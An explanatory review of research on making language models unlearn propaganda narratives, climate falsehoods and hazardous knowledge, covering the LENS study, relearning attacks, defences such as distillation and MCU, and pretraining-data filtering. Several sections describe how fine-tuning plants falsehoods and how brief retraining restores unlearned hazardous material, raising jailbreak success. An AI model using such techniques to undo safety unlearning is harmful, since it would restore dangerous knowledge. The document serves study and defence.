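Makovska and Fletcher designed LENS (Level-based Evaluation of Narrative Suppression) to test unlearning on such targets. Besides the NATO narrative, they chose one in which the United States uses Taiwan for its own ends and will abandon it when convenient. The four models have roughly 12 to 14 billion weights each: Gemma-12B, Alibaba's Qwen-14B, the Ukrainian model Lapa, and TAIDE-Gemma, a Taiwanese version of Gemma. They tested Gemma and Qwen in English, Ukrainian, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They tested Lapa only in English and Ukrainian, and TAIDE-Gemma in all the languages except Ukrainian, which it wrote too poorly. This gave 13 model-language pairs per narrative.

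The forget sets came from the models' own one- or two-sentence answers to direct questions. One annotator sorted the 381 answers. The narrative was the main explanation or as credible as any other in 257, a lesser possibility in 90, and rejected in 34. Only the 257 went into the forget sets, about ten for each combination of model, language and narrative. The training data contained no corrections, neutral replacement answers or refusals, so the experiment shows what happens when a developer only trains a model against certain answers.

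Makovska and Fletcher ran four methods for up to 260 steps each: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, and a version of gradient ascent with extra terms that protect normal text. All four changed only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. They then compared answers to the four kinds of question in LENS: direct ones, attributed ones that credit the narrative to "some commentators", contrastive ones that present it alongside a rival explanation, and abstract ones that replace the countries with letters.

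### Scoring suppression and collapse

A model can stop repeating a narrative simply because it no longer writes coherent sentences. To avoid rewarding this, Makovska and Fletcher use a Suppression-Collapse Efficiency score:

SCE = s(1 − g)²

Here s is the fraction of the original endorsements that has disappeared, and g is the share of answers after unlearning that are empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. Suppose a model endorses the narrative in 40 of 50 answers before unlearning and in 10 of 50 afterwards, when 5 answers are also unusable. Then s is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75, g is 5/50 = 0.1, and SCE is 0.75 × 0.9² = 0.608. With the same s but 25 unusable answers, SCE would be 0.19. If endorsements increase, s counts as zero.

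The researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every ten steps. Early checkpoints often still endorsed the narrative, and later ones could reduce endorsements mainly by producing broken text. The useful checkpoints lay in between, at no predictable step. The best step ranged from 70 to 250 with plain gradient ascent on the NATO narrative. Makovska and Fletcher chose each checkpoint by its score on 15 answers, then evaluated it on 150 answers that included the original 15.

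Careful stopping may explain why plain gradient ascent did well even though nothing in its loss prevents collapse. Pooled over all 13 pairs of model and language, it had the highest SCE of the four methods on the NATO narrative (0.52). Gradient ascent with the extra terms did best on the Taiwan narrative (0.56). NPO scored 0.49 on the NATO narrative and 0.50 on the Taiwan narrative.

### Results by kind of question

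The table pools selected checkpoints across models and languages. The before and after shares are calculated from the drops Makovska and Fletcher report.

| Narrative and question | Endorsed before | Endorsed after | Relative suppression (s) | Unusable answers | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, direct | 66% | 17% | 0.74 | 14% | 0.56 |
| NATO, attributed | 69% | 23% | 0.66 | 12% | 0.51 |
| NATO, contrastive | 44% | 13% | 0.70 | 8% | 0.59 |
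| Taiwan, direct | 57% | 13% | 0.77 | 4% | 0.72 |
| Taiwan, attributed | 55% | 18% | 0.68 | 2% | 0.66 |
| Taiwan, contrastive | 29% | 12% | 0.58 | 2% | 0.56 |

The figures for attributed and contrastive questions are the most impressive, because the forget sets contained only answers to direct questions. The same direct questions were used to produce the forget sets and to test the model, and Chew and colleagues warn that testing on training examples can overstate how much a model has forgotten. Relative suppression on direct questions was also lower, between 0.53 and 0.69, when one method was applied to all 13 pairs.

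Results for individual models varied widely. In Simplified Chinese, all four methods cut Qwen's endorsements of the Taiwan narrative from 45 of 150 answers to between 0 and 4. In Traditional Chinese, all four increased them, from 64 to between 88 and 103. The reason is unclear, since the model and the narrative were the same and the two forms of Chinese differ mainly in script. Gemma endorsed the NATO narrative in only 13 of 150 answers after unlearning, but 72% of its answers were unusable.

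Some of this variation may come from labeling errors. Makovska and Fletcher used an automatic classifier to count endorsements before and after unlearning. Of the 381 answers the annotator had sorted, the classifier correctly flagged 194 of the 257 endorsements, but it also flagged as endorsements 56 of the 90 answers that treated the narrative as a lesser possibility and 12 of the 34 that rejected it. All of these answers came from before unlearning, so the classifier's accuracy on the changed models is unknown. The large drops are probably real, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

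### What replaced the narrative

The training data contained no replacement answers, so the models had to draw on their earlier training, and they often produced an opposing explanation. When Makovska and Fletcher asked Gemma again why NATO expansion had forced Russia into conflict, it answered, "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to." This rejects the premise but overcorrects, because Ukraine did plan to join and had written that goal into its constitution in 2019.

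Makovska and Fletcher suggest that the opposing accounts were already in the models but that more dominant narratives had suppressed them. This is plausible, since making one answer less likely always makes others more likely, and the web has many rebuttals of this narrative. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and a model trained to avoid a statement may simply produce its negation.

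Other replacements were less useful than the original answers. The researchers asked Lapa, in Ukrainian, to summarise the view that NATO expansion caused the war. After unlearning, it answered only that Russian aggression, not NATO, had caused the war. A student who needed to know the argument would not find it in that answer.

One method cut Qwen's endorsements of the NATO narrative in Simplified Chinese from 87 to zero without producing any unusable answers, a perfect SCE. But when asked to compare the two explanations, the unlearned model no longer identified Russia's choice to start the war as the direct cause, as the original had. Its answer instead included a warning against reducing a complex struggle to a single cause and assigned responsibility to nobody.

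On the Taiwan narrative, one Gemma checkpoint went from 57 endorsements to 3. But when asked about the narrative, it replied that people who make this argument say Taiwan began as a temporary base for the Republic of China during the Second World War. The narrative makes no such claim, and the claim is false because Japan ruled the island throughout that war. SCE gives full credit to such answers because it has no term for accuracy.

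A rarer problem was that unlearned models named real countries when answering abstract questions. Asked about an expanding military bloc and an attack by a neighbouring state, one model brought up NATO, Russia and Ukraine unprompted. For the NATO narrative, such answers rose from 0 to 43 out of 27,720 after unlearning, and for the Taiwan narrative from 40 to 68. Unlearning had evidently not broken the association between the abstract story and the real countries. Gemma also became more likely to invent details. Asked what had forced State B into conflict with State C, it requested context before unlearning, but afterwards it answered that State C had refused to let State B search its ambassador's premises.

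Makovska and Fletcher did not train any model on answers that explain the narrative, so their experiment cannot show whether suppression works better than contextualisation. They also did not train the unlearned models further to see whether the narrative came back.

### Damage to other text

SCE covers only answers about the narrative, so Makovska and Fletcher also gave the models small multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reading. Scores changed by no more than five percentage points on the selected English checkpoints. The researchers also measured perplexity on the retain set's reference answers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point in a text. It barely changed in Qwen, but in TAIDE-Gemma it rose from about 2 to 445 after unlearning the NATO narrative, even though endorsements had fallen by only 22%. TAIDE-Gemma's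 checkpoint for the Taiwan narrative had a perfect SCE and a perplexity of 220. Lapa's perplexity rose to 153 and 48.

High perplexity doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, because a model that had only changed its style would also give the old wording a low probability. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) made models unlearn harmful material on subjects such as drugs, weapons and biology, then asked harmless questions built from keywords in that material. In the results they highlight, 75.2% of the answers got the lowest grade on a ten-point scale, which usually meant incomplete text or gibberish, although the original model could answer the questions. The figure was 98.7% on unrelated subjects, but this is not a typical failure rate, because Ko and colleagues had trained a program to find questions on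 those subjects that the unlearned model failed. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again opened new gaps elsewhere.

Maini and colleagues also found that unlearning damages knowledge outside the forget set, especially knowledge closely related to it. In one test, the model's knowledge of the other invented authors dropped sharply and its knowledge of real authors dropped less, while its answers about world facts stayed much the same. For the NATO narrative, the knowledge most at risk is probably the history of NATO and of Ukraine, which a model needs to explain what is wrong with the narrative.

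### Unlearning planted climate falsehoods

Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in an earlier study, *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*. They collected true and false claims about climate change from two existing datasets and had GPT-4-Turbo write a question for each. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the false claims to simulate a model that had absorbed misinformation in pretraining. The fine-tuned model gave answers such as "Global warming is a hoax", or plausible but wrong ones, such as a rise in sea levels of only 4.2 millimetres since 1993. Its answers about unrelated facts hardly changed, so a general test could easily have missed the problem.

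Fore and colleagues then tried to repair the model by unlearning the false claims, fine-tuning it on true ones, or letting it look up true claims before answering (retrieval). They tested it with one set of questions based on true claims and another based on false ones, and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the answers matched or contradicted reference claims.

| Version of Llama 2 | Matched a true claim | Contradicted a true claim | Matched a false claim |
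|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 6% | 11% |
| After planting falsehoods | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| Gradient difference | 41% | 11% | 17% |
| Gradient ascent | 24% | 45% | 26% |
| Fine-tuning on true claims | 59% | 18% | 22% |
| Retrieval | 59% | 23% | 26% |

Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning false examples reduces harmful answers more effectively than fine-tuning on true ones. Llama 2 repeated fewer false claims after unlearning with gradient difference than after fine-tuning, but it also gave far fewer correct answers. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 148 questions, in which case the difference in repeated falsehoods would be only eight answers. The difference was much larger in Llama 3, for which the researchers trained only an adapter. It repeated 3% of false claims after unlearning and 21% after fine-tuning.

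The advantage also depends on the unlearning method. Gradient ascent, which uses false examples alone, did worse than fine-tuning on all three measures in Llama 2. In Llama 3 it cut repeated falsehoods to 9%, but correct answers fell to 16%, about half their level before the repair. Gradient difference also trains on a retain set, so its success doesn't show that false examples are enough. The study also doesn't test contextualisation, because the true claims used for fine-tuning came without an explanation of the falsehoods they contradict.

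Unlearning probably worked better here than in LENS because the falsehoods had just been planted. Llama had learned about climate change in pretraining, and Fore and colleagues suggest that it could "fall back" on that knowledge once the false claims were gone. Chew and colleagues compared planted and pretrained knowledge using faces and landmarks. With the same NPO settings, planted knowledge dropped sharply during the first pass through the data, while pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly.

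They also argue mathematically that removing planted knowledge need not remove any other knowledge, because the developer can in principle restore the weights from before the planting. Under their assumptions, successfully removing pretrained knowledge always removes some other knowledge too. A developer who discovers recently planted falsehoods in a model may therefore not need unlearning if a clean earlier copy exists. The models in LENS already endorsed the narratives at release, so Makovska and Fletcher had no such copy to restore.

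## How well unlearning withstands further training

Makovska and Fletcher tested their models right after unlearning, but companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents, and anyone can retrain an open-weight one. Whether an unlearned narrative returns after such training depends on whether unlearning removed it from the weights or only made the model unlikely to produce it.

### Telling removal from hiding

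A model's answers can look the same whether unlearning removed information or only hid it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to tell the two apart. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on most of those facts, and ask it about the rest. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing one, such as the founding year of the World Health Organization, doesn't help anyone guess another, such as the year of an earthquake. If the model can recall the held-out facts after retraining, it must have had them all along.

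Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. Three of their datasets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, and hazardous knowledge from a multiple-choice test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The fourth contained birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They tried to remove this knowledge with gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted text. For each dataset, they then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157.

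Their main measure uses accuracy on the held-out facts:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so if the original model gets 60% right, guessing alone produces a recovery rate of 42%, far below 88%. With RMU, the years of events remained recoverable even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin much of the model's other knowledge.

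For the invented birth years, by contrast, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Those lower rates are probably close to guessing, since a model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. This was the only planted dataset tested, but the result fits Chew and colleagues' finding that planted knowledge is easier to unlearn. Studies that plant facts and then remove them, as Fore and colleagues did with climate falsehoods, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

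If facts return after this retraining, the test proves that the model still stored them. Facts that don't return may also still be in the weights, where this retraining failed to recover them, so the test can't prove that any facts are gone.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's outputs reveal little about how well unlearning will withstand further training. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two produced almost identical outputs in both languages. When they next trained both models on Korean text, the imitator learned Korean much faster than the model that had never seen it. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. Even a perfect score on a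 test like LENS therefore couldn't show that a narrative had been removed from the model's weights.

### Recovery after harmless training

Further training can restore forgotten material even when nobody intends it to. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, fine-tuned unlearned models on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts. Llama-3.2-3B, which had unlearned facts about real people, answered none of the multiple-choice questions about them correctly before this fine-tuning. Afterward, it answered between 8% and 33% correctly, depending on the unlearning method. The range for Qwen3-4B was 8% to 24%. These are the highest scores across several training settings, so a typical customer's fine-tuning might restore less.

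Some of the increase may also have come from the models going back to guessing. A model that knows nothing should still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, so a score of 0% suggests that unlearning had taught the models to avoid the correct answer. Facts about invented authors returned much less. Scores for word overlap with the original answers rose by about six percentage points at most.

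Of the four methods, NPO best withstood further training, but it also did the most damage. It cut Llama's accuracy from 89% to 56% on facts about real people that the model was supposed to keep.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier benchmark's finding that forgotten material returns most readily when the new training text is on the same topic. They noticed that the benchmark's models had been trained for different numbers of steps on different texts. When they gave every text the same number of steps, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much of the forgotten material as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

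Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form matters more than topic in determining whether further training restores unlearned information. In one experiment, a Llama 2 model unlearned ten invented authors, including their full names. The researchers then fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same authors restored no names, but fine-tuning on the full-name questions restored some after a few updates.

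Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrase that begins each answer, "The full name of the author is", and has less effect on the name that follows. Once harmless training makes the phrase likely again, the name comes back with it. To prevent this, they had GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps with the reworded questions, further training on the familiar wording no longer restored any names. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to know, with a word-overlap score of 0.41 out of 1 on the remaining authors, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions.

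### Why unlearning comes undone

Two other explanations concern the model's internals. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to rank directions by how much these lists vary along them. A few directions accounted for most of the variation.

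Unlearning changed the representations mainly along these dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor directions. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for a simplified model of training:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, retraining that reverses 90% of the change along the first reverses only about 2% along the second. The paper suggests that dominant directions carry features that many texts on a topic share, so almost any related example helps to restore them, while minor directions carry details specific to one example, which other examples can't supply.

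Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* that unlearning can leave a model at a sharp point in the loss landscape, where the forgetting works but a small change in the weights undoes it. In their example, a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO gave harmful answers again after one pass over a few dozen of the forgotten examples.

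Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, the algorithm estimates which small change to the weights would do most to undo the forgetting, then trains the model to keep forgetting even after that change. If g is the slope of the forget loss and ρ is the size of the change, the algorithm in effect minimises

forget loss + ρ × |g|

The second term penalises steepness, which pushes the model towards a flatter region where small changes have less effect. The two explanations are compatible because the retraining loss curves steeply in directions that retraining quickly restores.

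### Making unlearning last

Xiao and colleagues used their explanation to design a method called minor component unlearning (MCU). Before computing the unlearning loss, MCU subtracts the average representation and the most dominant directions, so training acts mainly on what remains. They added MCU to existing unlearning methods and evaluated the combinations with Deeb and Roger's retraining test.

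MLP Breaking, the base method in most of the table, pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) filters common patterns out of each weight update. The table gives accuracy on held-out WMDP questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: retrained | Biology: unlearned | Biology: retrained |
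|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Gradient ascent and NPO, the kinds of method used in LENS, gave almost no lasting protection here. CIR produced most of the improvement. MCU did little on its own but added a smaller gain when combined with CIR. The combination also barely changed the model's general knowledge.

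On cybersecurity, adding SAM to CIR worked better than adding MCU, while MCU did better on biology. These differences are too small to show which is best, because the held-out sets contain only about 40 and 29 questions. A control experiment supports the explanation behind MCU. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted the same number of middling or random directions, accuracy after retraining on cybersecurity stayed at about 37%, no better than with CIR alone.

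They also tried a stronger form of retraining, guided by the original model's internal representations. MCU with CIR held up well, with cybersecurity accuracy rising only from 25.8% to 28.7%. But anyone with the original model could simply use it instead. They didn't test jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) or quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision and can revive forgotten material.

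Li and colleagues use a different approach, update-matched unlearning. During unlearning, they repeatedly let a copy of the model relearn the forgotten material, record how its weights change, and train the original model so that the material stays forgotten when the same change is applied. They tested this defence on Llama with an unlearning method called gradient difference, using facts about real people. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on those facts was 10%, compared with 33% without the defence. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, its accuracy on the remaining facts was 11%, compared with 48% without the defence. The defence was less effective with RMU, another unlearning method, on facts about invented authors, where it reduced the score after such retraining from 88% to 52%.

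Li and colleagues also point out that a model can resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. One version of their defence kept recovery low, but when they then trained the model to classify news stories, it reached only 79% accuracy, compared with 82% without the defence. The full method reached 85%. Studies that report only how little a model relearns would miss this problem. Li and colleagues mostly used small adapters for both rehearsal and testing, and tested retraining of all the weights in only one of their main settings. They also found that adding SAM to NPO made recovery slightly worse, so the good result for SAM in the table may not carry over to other methods.

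Projection removes selected directions from a model's internal representations. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, made Llama 2 unlearn school questions about how genes produce traits, then retrained it on other biology questions. After five passes of retraining, accuracy on the forgotten questions was 38% with projection and around 50% with most other methods, compared with 35% for guessing. The test was fairly mild because the retraining used none of the forgotten questions.

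Of these methods, distillation makes unlearning most resistant to further training. Lee and colleagues trained a new model with random weights to imitate an unlearned one. The new model learned the wanted behaviour but relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. They also tried a version that needs less computation, which adds noise to the unlearned model's own weights and then repairs the damage by imitation. At its strongest setting, this version matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, but it still took 60 to 80% as much computation. The language models had about 100 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as those in LENS, although the researchers also report gains on WMDP.

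JensUn, a method tested in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), appears to produce lasting unlearning without requiring as much compute. Accuracy on the forgotten facts stayed at 3% after fine-tuning on unrelated data. In a harder test with three held-out topics, accuracy was 5% after 200 steps of relearning and 15% after 1,000. These results are much better than those for the older methods, but they can't be compared directly with the results for MCU or distillation because the facts and scoring differ.

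Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, survey research through mid-2026 and conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting. They define this strictly, as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. A method can fall short of that standard and still be useful, but a developer who relies on it should retest the model after every round of fine-tuning.

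### What carries over to narratives

These studies tested separate facts, skills or hazardous knowledge. With a manipulative narrative, the model should keep the knowledge, but its tendency not to endorse the story must survive further training. Deeb and Roger note that safety may only require making information hard enough to access.

Their test would also be hard to apply to a narrative, because its parts are not independent. A model retrained on the claims that NATO threatened Russia and that Russia had no alternative could infer who the narrative blames, even if it had never been trained on that conclusion. For comparison, researchers would need to retrain a model that had never encountered the narrative on the same claims. Such a model probably does not exist, because the narrative is so common on the web.

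Some of the findings probably apply to narratives. Models usually learn narratives in pretraining, and pretrained facts came back most readily. The LENS forget sets also contained only short answers to direct questions. If Yoon and colleagues are right about sentence form, training on harmless questions about why some other war began might restore the narrative. A forget set with more varied questions might prevent this, but none of these studies tested this with a narrative.

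If developers make a model unlearn several narratives one after another, the later rounds may also partly undo the earlier ones. When Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn biology, its accuracy on biology fell from 64% to 36%. That accuracy then rose to 41% after the model unlearned chemistry and to 45% after it unlearned physics.

Users of an ordinary chatbot can't change its weights, so whether unlearning lasts matters mainly for open-weight models and those that customers can fine-tune. Even with open weights, lasting unlearning would do little to stop a determined propagandist, because propaganda is easy to find and Waight and colleagues needed only 6,400 articles to shift a model's answers. Making hazardous technical knowledge difficult to recover from a model is worthwhile because that knowledge can be hard to find elsewhere. For propaganda, lasting unlearning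 is more useful against accidents, such as a narrative returning unnoticed after a business trains a model to answer customers' emails.

Unlearning also doesn't stop a narrative from reaching the model through a user's question or a web search. A model that had truly forgotten the narrative would then process it as new information and might be less able to explain what is wrong with it.

### Whether contextualising lasts longer

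Developers usually teach contextualisation by fine-tuning too, so later fine-tuning could erase it. None of these studies trained a model to explain a narrative and then measured how much of that behaviour survived further training, so they do not directly compare its durability with that of unlearning.

The closest evidence suggests that contextualisation may withstand further training less well than unlearning. Yoon and colleagues compared unlearning with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain questions. Fine-tuning on similarly worded harmless questions restored the lost answers far more easily after safety training than after unlearning. Contextualisation resembles safety training in that it leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model does with it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible mathematical explanation for such reversals,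 in which training makes unwanted answers less likely but leaves their internal structure intact, so later training on related text can make them likely again.

The comparison is limited, though, because a refusal is a short, standard response that teaches the model nothing about the subject, whereas a contextualised answer contains facts and reasons. Training on many varied explanations might strengthen knowledge that the model already has, which could make the behaviour harder to erase. Researchers could test this hypothesis by training one copy of a model to unlearn a narrative and another to explain it, fine-tuning both on the same harmless data, and counting how often each endorses the narrative afterwards.

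## Filtering or rewriting harmful text before pretraining

A developer training a model from scratch can filter or rewrite harmful text before the model learns from it, instead of trying to make the model forget it later. The main experiments used toxic language, harmful requests and hazardous biology, not political narratives, so their results apply to narratives only by analogy.

### What toxicity filters cost

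Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each and varied the training text. Their toxicity filter removed every document that scored above a cut-off on Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw that estimates whether readers would find a text profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. The strictest cut-off left 61% of the text.

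Models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even though the researchers fine-tuned every model on the recognition task before testing it. When the researchers instead removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, the resulting model recognised toxicity best on every test set.

Filtering also affected answers to ordinary questions. Average scores on a broad set of question-answering tests fell by 2.7% with the strictest filter and rose by 1.7% with the reverse filter. Longpre and colleagues note that the loss may come partly from training on less text, but that can't explain the gain from the reverse filter, which also removed text.

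If the same trade-off holds for propaganda, a filtered model would repeat less of it but be worse at detecting it in a user's question. For a chatbot that has to detect false premises, the loss would outweigh the gain. But propaganda differs from toxic text. Perspective detects offensive wording, so a calm article blaming NATO for the invasion of Ukraine would pass the filter.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

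In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining a model on more toxic text makes it easier to correct afterwards. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They then varied the proportion of added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points, while keeping the amount of clean text the same.

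Models produced more toxic output as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose, up to 20%. The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt asking for respectful answers, two kinds of fine-tuning, and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it generates text.

The table compares the clean model with the one that got 10% of its text from 4chan. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of test prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. Preference training is fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers.

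| Treatment | Training text | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | Clean | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 10% 4chan | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | Clean | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 10% 4chan | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | Clean | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
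| Weak steering | 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | Clean | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% 4chan | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic but ended up less toxic with every treatment. Strong steering brought its toxicity score down to 2.6 but made it clearly less fluent, so it is fairer to compare the two models at a similar loss. On Toxigen, weak steering of the 4chan model beat strong steering of the clean one and did much less damage. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly disappeared: medium steering brought the 4chan model to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering brought the clean model to 13.3 at 2.88. The gain from preference training held up on both tests, with almost no increase in loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained only a point or two.

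Li and colleagues think the 4chan model has a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1. E is 0 when vᵢ is at right angles to all the other directions and 1 when it coincides with one of them. If toxicity is entangled with, say, strong emotion, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from emotional writing. In a toy model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

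The evidence from the real models is weaker. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that distinguish toxic from harmless text using the activity of one component of the model. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text were more accurate than probes on the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average. Accuracy also rose among the best probes, which matter more because steering acts on the 30 components whose probes are most accurate.

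The benefit peaked at around 10%. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the right share by experiment, and they don't present 10% as a general rule.

The result has a drawback for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the 4chan model can leave out the steering and get the more toxic version. The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which contains many conspiracy theories as well as insults. The study measured only toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the posts made the model more likely to endorse the theories or better at recognising them.

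Developers can also keep toxic documents in the training data and limit what the model learns from them. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reduced toxic output up to tenfold compared with an untreated model, and up to threefold compared with standard methods applied later. These figures don't measure how well the model recognises toxicity.

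### How Safety Pretraining rewrites the web

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested a five-part method that is closer to contextualisation.

First, a GPT-4 model scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and gave a reason for each score. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the rest of the data, and each page received the higher of its two scores. This catches more harmful text but also produces more false alarms.

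Next, the small model Llama-3.1-8B rewrote harmful pages as podcasts, classroom lectures and other educational formats, using 12 prompts. This produced about 100 billion tokens of recontextualised data. The prompts asked for a disclaimer before any sensitive idea and an explanation of why the material is sensitive and how readers might misunderstand it. Each sentence also had to be safe when read alone. This matters because a model may learn a sentence without the warning before it. Under such a rule, a text about the NATO narrative could never state that NATO forced Russia to invade without attributing the claim.

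One published example shows how rewriting can blur or invent details. The original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees. The opening of the conversation mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. The original page doesn't mention trees, and the mob used a lamp post. Such changes hardly matter for a model learning about racism in general, but they could do real harm in rewritten propaganda, where the correction depends on dates, places and who did what.

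The third part covers the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5. A model turned them into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. The harm categories include disinformation. To add variety, the researchers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher.

For the fourth part, moral education texts, Llama turned these dialogues into ordinary web articles that make the same ethical points.

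The last part is a harmfulness tag, a marker inserted at random positions in text that the classifiers flagged as unsafe. The number of markers equals 5% of the text's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. Because safe text never contains the marker, the model learns to predict it near harmful content. As the model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, and chooses the most probable of the rest.

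### What the ablation shows

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights, then gave them all the same instruction and safety training, including examples of refusals. Afterwards, nearly every model refused the harmful requests in the tests. Differences appeared after the models were fine-tuned on harmless school maths problems. The table shows how often the models then fulfilled harmful requests, as the researchers added the parts one by one.

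| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags as well | about 8% |

The model trained on only the safest text did worse than the one trained on everything. The researchers' explanation is that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe material without being exposed to it. This fits the results of Longpre and Li, but keeping only text scored 0 also makes the data smaller and less varied, which could weaken the model in other ways.

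Rewriting accounts for a modest part of the widely quoted fall in attack success from 38.8% to about 8%. It cut attack success by 5 percentage points compared with training on raw text, or 10 compared with training on the safest text. Most of the fall came from teaching the model to refuse and from tagging harmful text. Refusal dialogues and the moral texts derived from them cut attack success by nearly 14 more points, and the tags cut it by about 12.

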